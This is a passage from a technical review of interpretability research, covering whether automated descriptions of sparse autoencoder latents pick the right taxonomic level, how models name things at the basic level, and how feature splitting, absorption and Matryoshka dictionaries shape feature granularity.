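A description can pass all of these tests and still not distinguish a latent from its neighbours. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed short labels that researchers had written by hand for 722 latents in two language models. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 latents in 18 layers. Some of these labels were too broad, since the researchers noted that certain "plural nouns" latents were active mainly in algebra or in scientific text.

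McCann argues that ordinary detection can't distinguish a description that is too broad from one that is too narrow, because it tests each latent separately. McCann proposes comparing a latent with its neighbours, meaning other latents that are often active on the same texts. A scoring model is given one text that activates only the first latent and one that activates only a neighbour, and judges which better fits the first latent's description. If "plural nouns" fits both texts equally well, the score will be about 0.5, the same as guessing. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, this would take roughly 32 times as much compute as detection. McCann has not yet tried the method on real descriptions.

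The 82.1% doesn't measure how many labels are too broad. More than half of the repeated labels appear in several layers, and latents in different layers could respond to the same inputs but have different roles in the computation. "Plural nouns" might then be exactly right for each of them. McCann also suggests dividing a description's detection score by the number of latents that share it, but this would divide the score of a correct "plural nouns" label by 101. The comparison between neighbours is better in this respect because it uses texts on which the two latents differ.

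### High scores for simple latents

Scores are also weak evidence of whether the latents themselves are broad or narrow. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random parameters, which had learned nothing from text. The descriptions of latents from both kinds of model got similar fuzzing scores in many cases, especially with larger models.

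Latents from random models tended to respond to one token or a few, while those from trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers. A latent for a single word is easy to describe accurately, so it can score as well as one for an abstract idea. Heap and colleagues conclude that standard scores don't measure how abstract a latent is, though they acknowledge that token variety is only a rough guide to abstractness. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similarly small gap in interpretability scores, with 0.90 for trained autoencoders and 0.87 for random baselines.

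A low score is ambiguous too, because the latent may have no simple pattern or the language model may have described a clear pattern incorrectly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* tries to avoid this problem by scoring latents without writing descriptions of them. That could help researchers compare autoencoders, but it can't show whether "dogs" or "beagles" is the better label for a particular latent.

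### Animal words in GemmaScope

Few tests have directly checked the taxonomic level of automated descriptions. One small exploratory test used GemmaScope, a collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. A small Gemma model processed 111 sentences of the form "The dog is a mammal", each with a different animal. The test covered the descriptions of the five latents most active on each animal's name, 555 descriptions in total.

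| What the description referred to | Number |
|---|---|
| Nothing related to the animal | 461 |
| Animals in general | 78 |
| The animal's class, such as mammals | 7 |
| The particular kind of animal, such as dogs | 7 |
| The word itself, such as uses of the word "cat" | 2 |

Of the 94 related descriptions, 83% were at the broadest level. This would fit a tendency to describe latents too broadly, but the evidence is weak. The test sorted descriptions by keyword, so it would have missed "equine" for a horse. It used a single sentence template and only the last layer of a small model, where many latents may relate more to the next word than to the animal. Many of the 555 descriptions also appeared repeatedly, so they are not independent evidence.

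More importantly, the test didn't check what else activated the latents. The latent most active on "lion" had a description about animals in general. That description would be correct if the latent also responded to snakes and sparrows, but too broad if it responded only to big cats.

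## Do models name and represent things at the human basic level?

If language models have learned people's habit of saying "dog" rather than "animal" or "poodle", they could describe units with basic-level words even when the units respond to something broader or narrower. This habit would not show whether networks also favour the basic level internally.

### Naming pictures in a few words

Sawyer and colleagues tested whether two small open models that accept images, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo 7B-D, name things at the basic level. They took 50 images from each of Ecoset's 565 categories, 28,250 in all, and asked the models to describe the main subject "in minimal words". An answer counted as basic-level if it contained Ecoset's word for the image. They then repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to name the relevant kind of expert, say it was one, and describe the subject in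 that role.

Llama used Ecoset's word in 60% of its answers and Molmo in 52%. The rates fell to 54% and 49% under the expert prompt. Both models also used Ecoset's word slightly more often for biological things than for other objects. Sawyer and colleagues tested these differences with z statistics, which divide a difference by the size that chance would typically produce, but the values they report are much higher than their counts support.

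| Comparison | Model | Rates | Printed z | z from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or expert prompt | Llama | 60% and 54% | 77 | 14 |
| | Molmo | 52% and 49% | 17 | 7 |
| Biological or not, ordinary prompt | Llama | 63% and 59% | 38 | 7 |
| | Molmo | 54% and 51% | 30 | 4 |
| Biological or not, expert prompt | Llama | 60% and 51% | 50 | 14 |
| | Molmo | 49% and 49% | 9 | −0.7 |

Values above about 2.6 would be significant at the 1% level, so only the last comparison changes from a clear difference to none. But even the corrected values are too high, because they are calculated as if 50 pictures of anchors were 50 independent tests. A model that calls one anchor an anchor will probably do the same for most of the others.

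The larger problem is that a failure to match does not show whether an answer is narrower than the label, broader or wrong. If the label is "dog", then "poodle", "animal" and "sandwich" all fail to match. Sawyer and colleagues describe all 12,870 of Llama's non-matching answers under the expert prompt as subordinate or superordinate, which does not allow for wrong answers. Conversely, "kitchen chair" counts as basic-level because it contains "chair". The fall in matches under the expert prompt could therefore come from narrower names, broader names or errors. Some of it could also come from the limit of 30 tokens per answer, since the model had to use some of them on its role before describing anything.

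Sawyer and colleagues treat 50% as the rate that shows a human-like preference, reasoning that people use the basic level most. But a level can be the most common of three with just over a third of the answers, and a model that picked words at random would almost never match Ecoset's label. People's answers for the same pictures would be a better comparison, but the study doesn't have them. Rosch's students nearly always gave basic-level names, but they were naming pictures chosen as clear examples.

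Without a request for brevity, the models wrote long descriptions that showed no clear preference for any level. The safest reading is that these two models often use an everyday noun when they have to be brief.

### The narrower names a model can produce

Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, tested Qwen2.5VL-7B on pictures of flowers, food and pets, plus two harder sets of car and aircraft models. They used a language model, rather than word matching, to separate wrong answers from correct ones and to grade how specific the correct ones were. "Dog" for a Samoyed was graded as generic, while "warbler" for a golden-winged warbler was only "less specific". On the harder sets, almost 75% of Qwen2.5VL-7B's answers were generic.

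They then ran the model 64 times on each picture and kept the best answer, which was much more specific and more often correct. They concluded that the model already had much of the knowledge it needed. Luck could explain part of the improvement, since someone guessing at random among 20 breeds would name the right one at least once in 64 tries 96% of the time.

Their training experiment is better evidence. For each picture, they rewarded answers that were as specific as the model's best from several attempts, so the reward didn't push it to guess when it could do no better than "bird". They trained only on pictures of birds, yet the model's answers for flowers, food, pets, cars and aircraft became more specific with no loss of accuracy. Pictures of birds can't teach a model to tell two aircraft apart, so it must already have been able to, and the training changed how readily it used the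 narrower name. Telling the model to be specific worked less well, because its answers became more specific but also more often wrong.

Other changes to the test affect how much a model seems to know. *You May Speak Freely* (2025) compared two ways of getting a species name from a model. One told the model to answer with only the species and restricted its output to valid choices. The other let the model answer freely and extracted its choice afterwards, which raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points for Qwen-2.5VL, 7 for Llama 3.2 Vision and 8 for a third model. Researchers can also show the model the granularity they want by including a few example answers in the prompt, as *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) does.

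Models' naming habits may come partly from their language component. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the choice of language model strongly affected colour names, independently of visual processing. The models also used 21 common colour terms, not the 11 basic ones found in studies of people. Colours don't form a taxonomy like that of dogs, but the result shows that a model can learn names from people and still end up with a different vocabulary.

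### Kinds of dog and kinds of fir

In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of 187 categories, such as dogs, pasta and drinking glasses. They then gave the same task to eight models, six that worked only with text and two that also accepted pictures.

The number of kinds people named varied widely by category. At least 10% of participants named each of 31 kinds of dog and 31 kinds of pasta, but only one kind of sunflower reached that threshold. The models' lists overlapped little with people's. For the best-matching model, 25% of the kinds that came most readily to people also came first for the model, and the overlap for the top five was 24%. Low overlap doesn't always mean a bad list. For dog, that model gave German shepherd, golden retriever, beagle, labrador and Siberian husky, three of which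 were in people's top five. Llama 3.1 70B listed 26 real kinds of orchid, compared with five from people.

The model also invented some names, and about 18% of its answers never appeared in a large collection of Italian web text. A few of these were understandable phrases, such as "hallway dresser", but others extended a pattern too far, as when the model produced a five-armed candelabrum and then one with 13 arms. A narrow name from a language model can therefore sound like an established category when none exists.

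In a second test, each model saw up to ten kinds that people had listed and had to identify the category. The models chose correctly from 187 basic-level categories 84–98% of the time, but from 12 superordinate categories only 38–64% of the time, even though guessing is much harder with 187 options. The basic-level advantage may partly reflect the wording of the test, because Pedrotti and colleagues point out that the kinds often contain the basic-level word. For example, the Italian for "Christmas tree" is literally "Christmas fir", which includes "fir" but not "plant". The superordinate list also has both "furniture" and "furnishing", so some of the errors may reflect unclear options.

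"Fir" may not be a basic-level category. For Rosch's American students the basic level was "tree", so in this part of the taxonomy the test may compare two levels without including the one people prefer.

### Why networks may learn broad distinctions first

The names a model gives things are outputs, so we need other evidence to tell at what level it represents those things internally. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) works out how one simple kind of network learns a taxonomy. The network receives an item's identity, such as "canary", and predicts the item's properties, such as "can fly". It has two layers of weights and is linear, so each layer only multiplies and adds. This makes it far simpler than a modern network but allows an exact solution.

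The solution divides the training data into distinctions, such as animals versus plants or birds versus fish. Each has a strength *s*, a singular value of the matrix that relates items to properties. If the network starts with almost no knowledge, what it has learned of a distinction grows over time *t* as

*a*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

where *a*₀ is the tiny starting value and τ is larger when learning is slower. The curve stays near zero for a while, climbs quickly and levels off at *s*. Learning takes about (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/*a*₀), so a distinction that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long.

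Broad distinctions tend to be stronger because more items differ along them. Suppose a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The distinction between animals and plants then has a relative strength of √3, or about 1.7, while canary versus salmon and oak versus rose each have a strength of 1. The network learns to separate animals from plants in roughly 60% of the time it needs for the other two distinctions. A one-layer network learns all three at nearly the same time, so the order depends on the network's depth as well as on the data.

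This theory doesn't predict that networks learn the middle level first. In the earlier example of eight kinds of pet and furniture, category utility was highest for "dog", "cat", "chair" and "table". But the same features give the distinction between animals and furniture a strength of √11 (about 3.3), compared with √7 (about 2.6) for dogs versus cats and 1 for beagles versus poodles. The network would therefore learn the broadest distinction first.

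Saxe and colleagues found that the middle level becomes stronger in data where its categories have negative similarity, which means roughly that they are opposed on more properties than they share. In the eight-item example, dogs versus cats becomes the strongest distinction only if a dog is less like a cat than like a chair, which is hard to believe of real pets. A more plausible source of a basic-level advantage, which they also mention, is that people use some names more often than others. A network that learns from human labels or text would pick up that imbalance even if the things themselves had no special middle level.

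### Which pictures a network treats as similar

Real image models don't always represent the broad distinctions well. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, compared them with people on an odd-one-out task. People saw three pictures and picked the one least like the others. For a model, the researchers found the two pictures with the most similar representations and counted the third as its choice. Their dataset, called Levels, contains the answers of 473 people to three kinds of question:

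- Coarse questions show pictures from three different categories.
- Fine questions show three pictures from the same category.
- Class-boundary questions show two pictures from one category and one from another.

They then trained the models to judge pictures more like people do, with a method called AligNet. They adjusted one large model to match human judgements of pictures from THINGS, had it judge 10 million sets of three ImageNet pictures, and trained the other models to reproduce its judgements. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model agreed with most people, before and after this training.

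| Model | Original training | Coarse | Fine | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet labels | 36 → 68 | 46 → 60 | 89 → 94 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 35 → 69 | 41 → 60 | 94 → 94 |
| CapPa | Writing captions | 43 → 66 | 49 → 60 | 70 → 93 |
| SigLIP | Matching pictures to text | 47 → 68 | 53 → 61 | 82 → 94 |
| DINOv1 | Pictures only | 52 → 66 | 63 → 63 | 90 → 94 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures only | 57 → 69 | 58 → 62 | 90 → 93 |
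| People | | 62 | 66 | 89 |

On coarse questions, the two models trained on ImageNet labels scored barely above the 33% expected from guessing, although they matched people at class boundaries. Before the extra training, ViT-B represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits that shared their colour, texture or background. Afterwards, it represented lizards as closer to other animals. In general, pictures from the same basic-level category moved closer together, those from the same superordinate category moved somewhat closer, and those from different superordinate categories moved apart.

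The human score is how often one person agrees with the majority of the others. A model can match the majority more often than a typical person does, so the scores above the human ones don't mean that the models judge similarity better than people.

The theory that networks learn broad distinctions first is compatible with these results, because it describes what a network learns when its training targets contain the hierarchy. In Saxe's network, the outputs include properties that all animals share. An ImageNet classifier only has to produce the right class, and nothing in the labels indicates that a lizard is more like a frog than like a fig, so the hierarchy is mostly absent from its training targets.

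The high class-boundary scores also don't show a preference for the basic level. Those questions are easier for everyone, because two of the three pictures show the same kind of thing. Levels doesn't test subordinate categories either. Muttenthaler and colleagues merged ImageNet's dog breeds into a single category so that dogs wouldn't dominate, then drew pictures from one breed at a time. A fine-grained question could therefore show three beagles, but no question tests whether a beagle is more like another beagle than like a poodle.

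They also compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on Ecoset, whose labels are closer to the basic level. In their figures, each dataset's networks matched people better in six of 12 comparisons, although they say that the Ecoset networks did worse in most settings. Ecoset was ahead for three of the four network designs on coarse questions, and ImageNet was ahead for three of the four at class boundaries. Broader training labels may therefore help with broader judgements, but the evidence is weak because the datasets differ in other ways and all the test pictures came from ImageNet.

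Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model that answered the questions in words, did better without AligNet. It gave the same answer as most people on 61% of coarse questions, 61% of fine ones and 90% of class-boundary ones. Poor coarse judgements are evidently not a fixed property of neural networks.

### Furniture, fruit and typical birds

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of language models with classic psychological data. They used 1,049 items that psychologists in the 1970s had sorted into 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and birds. For each of more than 40 models, they grouped the vectors that represent the items' names by similarity and compared the groups with the human categories.

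The main measure of agreement is 0 for chance and 1 for identical groupings. It averaged about 0.45 for models' input vectors and about 0.55 at whichever layer agreed best. Model size didn't matter much. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or exceeding models up to 100 times larger.

Agreement within the categories was much weaker. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues tested whether the vector for "robin" was closer to the vector for "bird" than the vector for "penguin" was. The correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. Layers that separated the categories best tended to do worse on typicality. The test is fairly crude, since the vector for "bird" also reflects how people use the word in sentences.

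Most of the study's categories are superordinate, so it offers limited evidence about the basic level. It shows that language models have something like "furniture", but not whether "chair" is more prominent. The same limit applies to its analysis of OLMo-7B during training. Agreement rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. This would fit a theory in which models learn broad categories early, but the study didn't track narrower ones for comparison.

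Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. On their measure, groups score better when their members have similar vectors, and the method that formed the models' groups minimises the spread of vectors within each group. Human categories were therefore almost bound to score worse, whatever people's concepts are like.

### Hierarchy as geometry

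In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Kiho Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that relabelled ImageNet, proposed a way that a language model could represent every level at once. They start from the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space, and that moving in this direction makes the model more likely to express the concept without affecting unrelated concepts.

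Suppose a researcher changes the activations so that the model writes about a fish instead of a bird. Both are animals, so the change shouldn't affect how likely the model is to write about an animal. This works if the vector for bird is the vector for animal plus a refinement at right angles to it:

**v**(bird) = **v**(animal) + **r**, where **r** · **v**(animal) = 0

If the vector for fish has the same form with a different refinement, subtracting one vector from the other cancels the animal part. The inner product of **v**(animal) with either vector is the same, |**v**(animal)|², so a single probe can detect animals of every kind. According to the summary in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a set of alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish then forms the corners of a simplex, which generalizes the triangle to any number of dimensions.

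Right angles alone are weak evidence for this account because, as *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) explains, random vectors in a space with many dimensions almost always meet at close to a right angle. With 2,048 dimensions, as in Gemma 2B, the cosine of the angle between two random vectors is typically about 0.02, where 0 is an exact right angle. The prediction that bird and fish share an animal component is a better test, because random vectors wouldn't share one.

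Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the hierarchy exists but give a simpler explanation. Words that are close together in WordNet also tend to appear near each other in text. After correcting for word frequency, they found that this tendency falls roughly exponentially with WordNet distance, by about 70% per step in their fit.

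They proved that, in an idealised taxonomy, this pattern is enough to produce a hierarchy. Apart from one direction that reflects only depth, the strongest directions in the word vectors separate the broadest branches, such as animals and plants. Weaker directions separate progressively finer branches, such as birds from fish and flowers from trees. If the vectors have too few dimensions, the finest distinctions are lost first. They found the same hierarchical structure in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns from neighbouring words, and in the vectors Gemma 2B uses to choose its next word. A hierarchy inside a language model therefore doesn't show that the model has a special mechanism for categories.

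Neither account singles out the basic level. Kiho Park and colleagues treat the step from animal to bird like any other, and in Nava and Wyart's theory only the distance between two words matters. Their correction for word frequency also removes one of the most likely sources of a basic-level advantage, which is that people write "dog" far more often than "beagle". *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) makes the general point that taxonomies are "not psychologically uniform", and any account of hierarchical representation should allow for this.

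Fixed vectors may also not fully capture how models represent concepts. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that some concepts need several dimensions, and a recent argument that a concept consists of relations that stay stable across contexts. If so, "dog" may have no single location in a model, and a researcher looking for it could find a broader or narrower concept depending on the input sentence.

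### If the describing model shares the habit

A model's usual word for a thing is thus a poor guide to the level at which the model represents it. Qwen gave generic names for aircraft that it could often identify more precisely. The image classifiers, by contrast, could name narrow classes but hardly represented what animals have in common. Changing the prompt can also change the word a model uses without changing its weights.

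If a model that writes automated descriptions tends to name things at the basic level, as people do, its descriptions could be too broad or too narrow. It might describe a latent for beagles and a latent for hounds both as "dogs", which is too broad for either. It might also describe a latent for all mammals as "dogs" if dogs were common among the examples, which would be too narrow. The effect should be weaker when the examples are texts that contain the word "beagle", and stronger when the model has to supply a word itself, as with pictures or a pattern of behaviour that isn't named in the text.

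It isn't clear that this happens in practice. In the small GemmaScope test, most of the relevant descriptions referred to animals in general, which looks more like vagueness than a pull towards "dog". A proper test would need some units that researchers already know are broader than the basic level and some that they know are narrower. If the descriptions of both kinds err towards the basic level, the naming habit is the likely cause.

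A scoring model trained on human text may share the bias and be as lenient towards everyday words as La Rosa and Gilpin's volunteers were. Asking for more specific descriptions helps only up to a point, because Qwen made more mistakes when told to be specific.

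## What sets the level of the features a sparse autoencoder finds?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn without labels. Whether a latent covers beagles, dogs or animals depends mostly on what training rewards and how the researcher's choices of dictionary size and sparsity affect that.

### What training rewards

An SAE rebuilds an activation vector **x** from an offset **b** and the directions of its active latents. It computes the latents' strengths as

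**f** = ReLU(W**x** + **c**)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If **x̂** is the rebuilt vector, training adjusts W, **c**, **b** and the directions to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

L = |**x** − **x̂**|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ)

The first term of the training loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, and the researcher sets its weight, λ. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. A TopK SAE keeps only the K strongest latents for each input, while a BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of K per input across a batch.

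This objective can favour one level of category over another, even though it doesn't refer to categories. In the earlier example of eight kinds of pet and furniture, each kind has one feature of its own, each basic category has three and each superordinate category has one. Suppose the features are unit vectors at right angles to each other, only one latent can be active at a time, and there is no offset **b**. The best dictionary then depends on how many latents it can have.

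| Latents available | What they cover | Share of the activations' squared length rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | animal, furniture | 55% |
| 4 | dog, cat, chair, table | 90% |
| 8 | beagle, poodle and so on | 100% |

Going from two latents to four reduces the error much more than going from four to eight, because of the same clustering of features that gave "dog" the highest category utility. A plot of error against dictionary size would therefore bend at four latents, which is the basic level. But an SAE with eight latents will still use all eight and end up at the level of breeds.

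A dictionary of 14 latents could cover all three levels. A beagle would then activate the animal, dog and beagle latents, although the beagle latent alone could reconstruct the same vector. The penalty is larger for three active latents than for one, so training favors dropping the broad latents even when the dictionary has room for them.

### Feature splitting

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting, in which a larger SAE dictionary has several specific latents where a smaller one has a single general latent. One of their SAEs had a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three latents instead, one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The researchers also saw latents for mathematical text in general replaced by latents for particular kinds of mathematics.

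Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simpler case in a GemmaScope SAE with about 16,000 latents. One latent detected tokens starting with a lowercase "l", and another detected tokens starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits automatically, they trained a probe on the most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on up to 15. If adding a latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. For L, the second latent added about 0.08 and each later one added less than 0.01. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs, which have fewer latents active per token.

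Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting much of a problem, because both latents are easy to find and either level could be more useful. But a researcher who looks for a single "starts with L" latent may find one that covers only part of that category. The same would be true of "dog" in an SAE with separate latents for small and large dogs.

### Feature absorption

Splitting at least leaves a full set of narrower latents. Feature absorption leaves a broad latent with holes in it.

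Suppose that 20% of tokens concern animals, and a quarter of those concern elephants. If an SAE has separate latents for animals and elephants, 15% of tokens activate only the animal latent and 5% activate both, so the average is 0.15 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.25 active latents per token. The reconstruction is exactly the same if the animal direction is added to the elephant latent's own direction and the animal latent stays inactive whenever the elephant latent is active. No token then needs more than one latent, and the average falls to 0.20, but the animal latent misses the quarter of animal tokens that concern elephants.

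Chanin and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let *p* be the probability that the broad feature occurs alone and *q* the probability that it occurs with the narrow one. If δ measures the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, the expected total strength of the two latents is

*p* + (2 − δ)*q*

The reconstruction is perfect for any δ, so training can always reduce the penalty by increasing absorption. The proof allows a latent's direction to grow longer as it absorbs another. Many SAEs instead fix the length of every direction at one. The elephant latent would then need a strength of √2, and absorption would reduce the total in the example from 0.25 to about 0.22 instead of 0.20.

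A tiny SAE trained on artificial data with four known features recovered all four perfectly when the features occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the broader of the two, and the other two features were unaffected. Absorption was only partial if the strength of the broad feature varied from input to input. The latent for the broad feature had a strength of 1.00 when that feature occurred alone, but 0.22 or less when the narrow feature was also present.

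For language models, Chanin and colleagues studied first letters, because the right answer is known for every token and the hierarchy is strict (the word "short" always starts with S). One GemmaScope latent looks like a good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not activate on "short", which activates a latent for that word instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the main latent's. This weaker alignment is offset by its activation on "short", which is about five times as strong as the main latent's on its own words. Setting the "short" latent to zero made the model much less confident that the word begins with S. Doing so had little effect if the researchers first removed the part of the latent's direction that lies along the probe, so the latent was carrying the information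 about the letter.

A token counted as absorbed if all the main latents for its letter were inactive, a probe could still identify the letter, and one other latent clearly supplied the information. Every SAE tested had some absorption, including hundreds from GemmaScope and others trained on Llama and Qwen models. Larger and sparser SAEs had more. The true rates are probably higher, because the count excludes cases in which the main latent is weakly active or several latents share the information. The method also works only up to layer 17 of the Gemma model, because by layer 18 the model has moved the letter information to another token.

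The argument about sparsity applies to any strict hierarchy, which by definition includes a taxonomy. But spelling is an unusual test case for studying categories, and the problem may not be as severe for "animal" as for "starts with S".

Absorption also makes an ordinary description misleading. If an animal latent is inactive on elephants but active on cats, snakes and sparrows, someone who looked at its active examples would reasonably label it "animals" and might easily not notice that elephants were missing. People also make exceptions, as when they say "penguin" instead of "bird", but they do so for unusual members of a category and still know that a penguin is a bird. In an SAE, any member that has its own latent is an exception, even if it is typical of the category.

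### Is there one correct set of features?

A small SAE may find "dog" where a large one finds "beagle". In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough SAE would find the network's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken into smaller ones).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether SAEs are complete by moving latents from one SAE into another, a method it calls stitching. It uses eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from GemmaScope. If adding a latent from a larger SAE reduces a smaller one's error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it increases the error, the smaller SAE already had that information and now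 counts it twice. In that case, the latent can replace its nearest equivalents in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doubles in size, about a third of the latents are new. The rest mostly represent what the smaller SAE already covered, but more sparsely. In one experiment, adding the new latents and swapping in the others could turn an SAE with 768 latents step by step into one with 12,288, and reconstruction improved on average along the way.

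Granularity is therefore only part of what changes with dictionary size. A larger dictionary has narrower versions of the smaller one's latents, as well as latents for things the smaller one left out. The proportion of each is approximate. Testing every combination of latents would take too much compute, so Leask and colleagues sorted latents by the similarity of their directions, with a cutoff of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for GemmaScope. A different cutoff would move some latents from one group to the other.

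The test of whether latents are atomic used a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents. It split a latent for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts tended to resemble latents in smaller SAEs, so a large SAE's latents can be combinations of a smaller one's.

The Einstein example involves more than category levels, because "scientist" is a category Einstein belongs to, while "Germany" is a place associated with him. Large SAEs can also reduce the number of active latents by merging independent properties. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one is active. "Blue square" is narrower than "square", but a combination like this need not be a category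 that anyone would name.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that training a bigger SAE leads to the one correct list of features. They are weaker evidence about the network itself, which could have canonical units that SAEs fail to find. A meta-SAE doesn't reveal the true atoms either, because it is also an SAE and someone has to choose its dictionary size. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

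### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs try to keep broad and narrow latents in the same dictionary. They are named after Russian nesting dolls, because a small dictionary sits inside a larger one, which sits inside a larger one still. Each has to rebuild the activations without help from the latents outside it. If the nested sizes are *m*₁ < *m*₂ < … < *m*ₖ, and **x̂**ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents alone, training minimises

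L = |**x** − **x̂**ₘ₁|² + |**x** − **x̂**ₘ₂|² + … + |**x** − **x̂**ₘₖ|²

along with a limit on the number of active latents and a small auxiliary term.

In the elephant example, suppose the smallest dictionary has room for the animal latent but not the elephant one. It can rebuild the animal part of an elephant's activation, leaving only the elephant part as error. If the animal latent did not activate on elephants, both parts would be missing and the squared error would double. The animal latent therefore has to stay active on elephants even though a later latent covers them.

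Bussmann and colleagues first showed the problem in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, and also a latent for female names without such exceptions.

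They then trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with five nested dictionaries, ranging from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. The table compares one of these SAEs with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the first-letter test. Both averaged 40 active latents per token.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

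That is a large improvement for a loss of two percentage points in reconstruction and about 50% more training time. But the researcher still strongly influences the levels by choosing how many dictionaries to nest and how large to make them. When Bussmann and colleagues used three dictionaries instead of five, or gave more weight to the largest dictionary's error, absorption got worse.

### Dictionaries the size of a kingdom

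If nested dictionaries produce levels, perhaps a researcher could match them to those of a known taxonomy. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, tried this with iNaturalist, whose photographs come with biological classifications. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents, sizes meant to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families.

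For each latent, they took the 16 pictures that activated it most and found the narrowest biological group shared by each pair. They averaged the depth of these groups, counting a kingdom as 1 and a family as 5. For example, two pictures of different birds would score at least 3, because birds are a class. They also gave each latent a MonoSemanticity score, which is higher when the pictures that activate it are more alike according to another vision model.

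| Part of the dictionary | Rank it was sized for | Average depth | Average MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | kingdom (1) | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| Second | phylum (2) | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| Third | class (3) | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| Fourth | order (4) | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| Fifth | family (5) | 4.06 | 0.24 |

Pach and colleagues conclude that the nested dictionaries can be aligned with a human hierarchy. Later latents tend to be narrower, but they match biological ranks poorly. The first part of the dictionary has a deeper average rank than the second, and the averages span little more than one rank, although the dictionary sizes were meant to span five. The first average comes from only three latents, so it may partly reflect chance. Using only the 16 pictures that activate each latent most strongly probably also makes broad latents look narrower than they are. For example, a latent for all animals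 might be most active on 16 owls.

The MonoSemanticity score rises more steadily. When 71 people compared pairs of picture sets and chose the more focused one, they agreed with the score about 79% of the time. However, the name is misleading, because a latent with one broad meaning can score low. A latent that responds to every kind of animal and nothing else would have a low score, because a snake looks nothing like a sparrow. A latent that responds to phones and rulers would also have a low score, so the score doesn't distinguish broad latents from mixed ones.

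When this score is used to measure breadth, the effect of dictionary size looks more complicated than it does in the examples of splitting. Pach and colleagues also trained Matryoshka SAEs of six sizes on the last layer of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The highest-scoring latent went from 0.82 in the smallest SAE to 1.00 in the largest, which was 64 times as large. As size increased, the average score rose from 0.16 to 0.23 and then fell to 0.13. So the largest dictionary had some extremely narrow latents, but its latents were not narrower on average.

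### Whole branches of ImageNet

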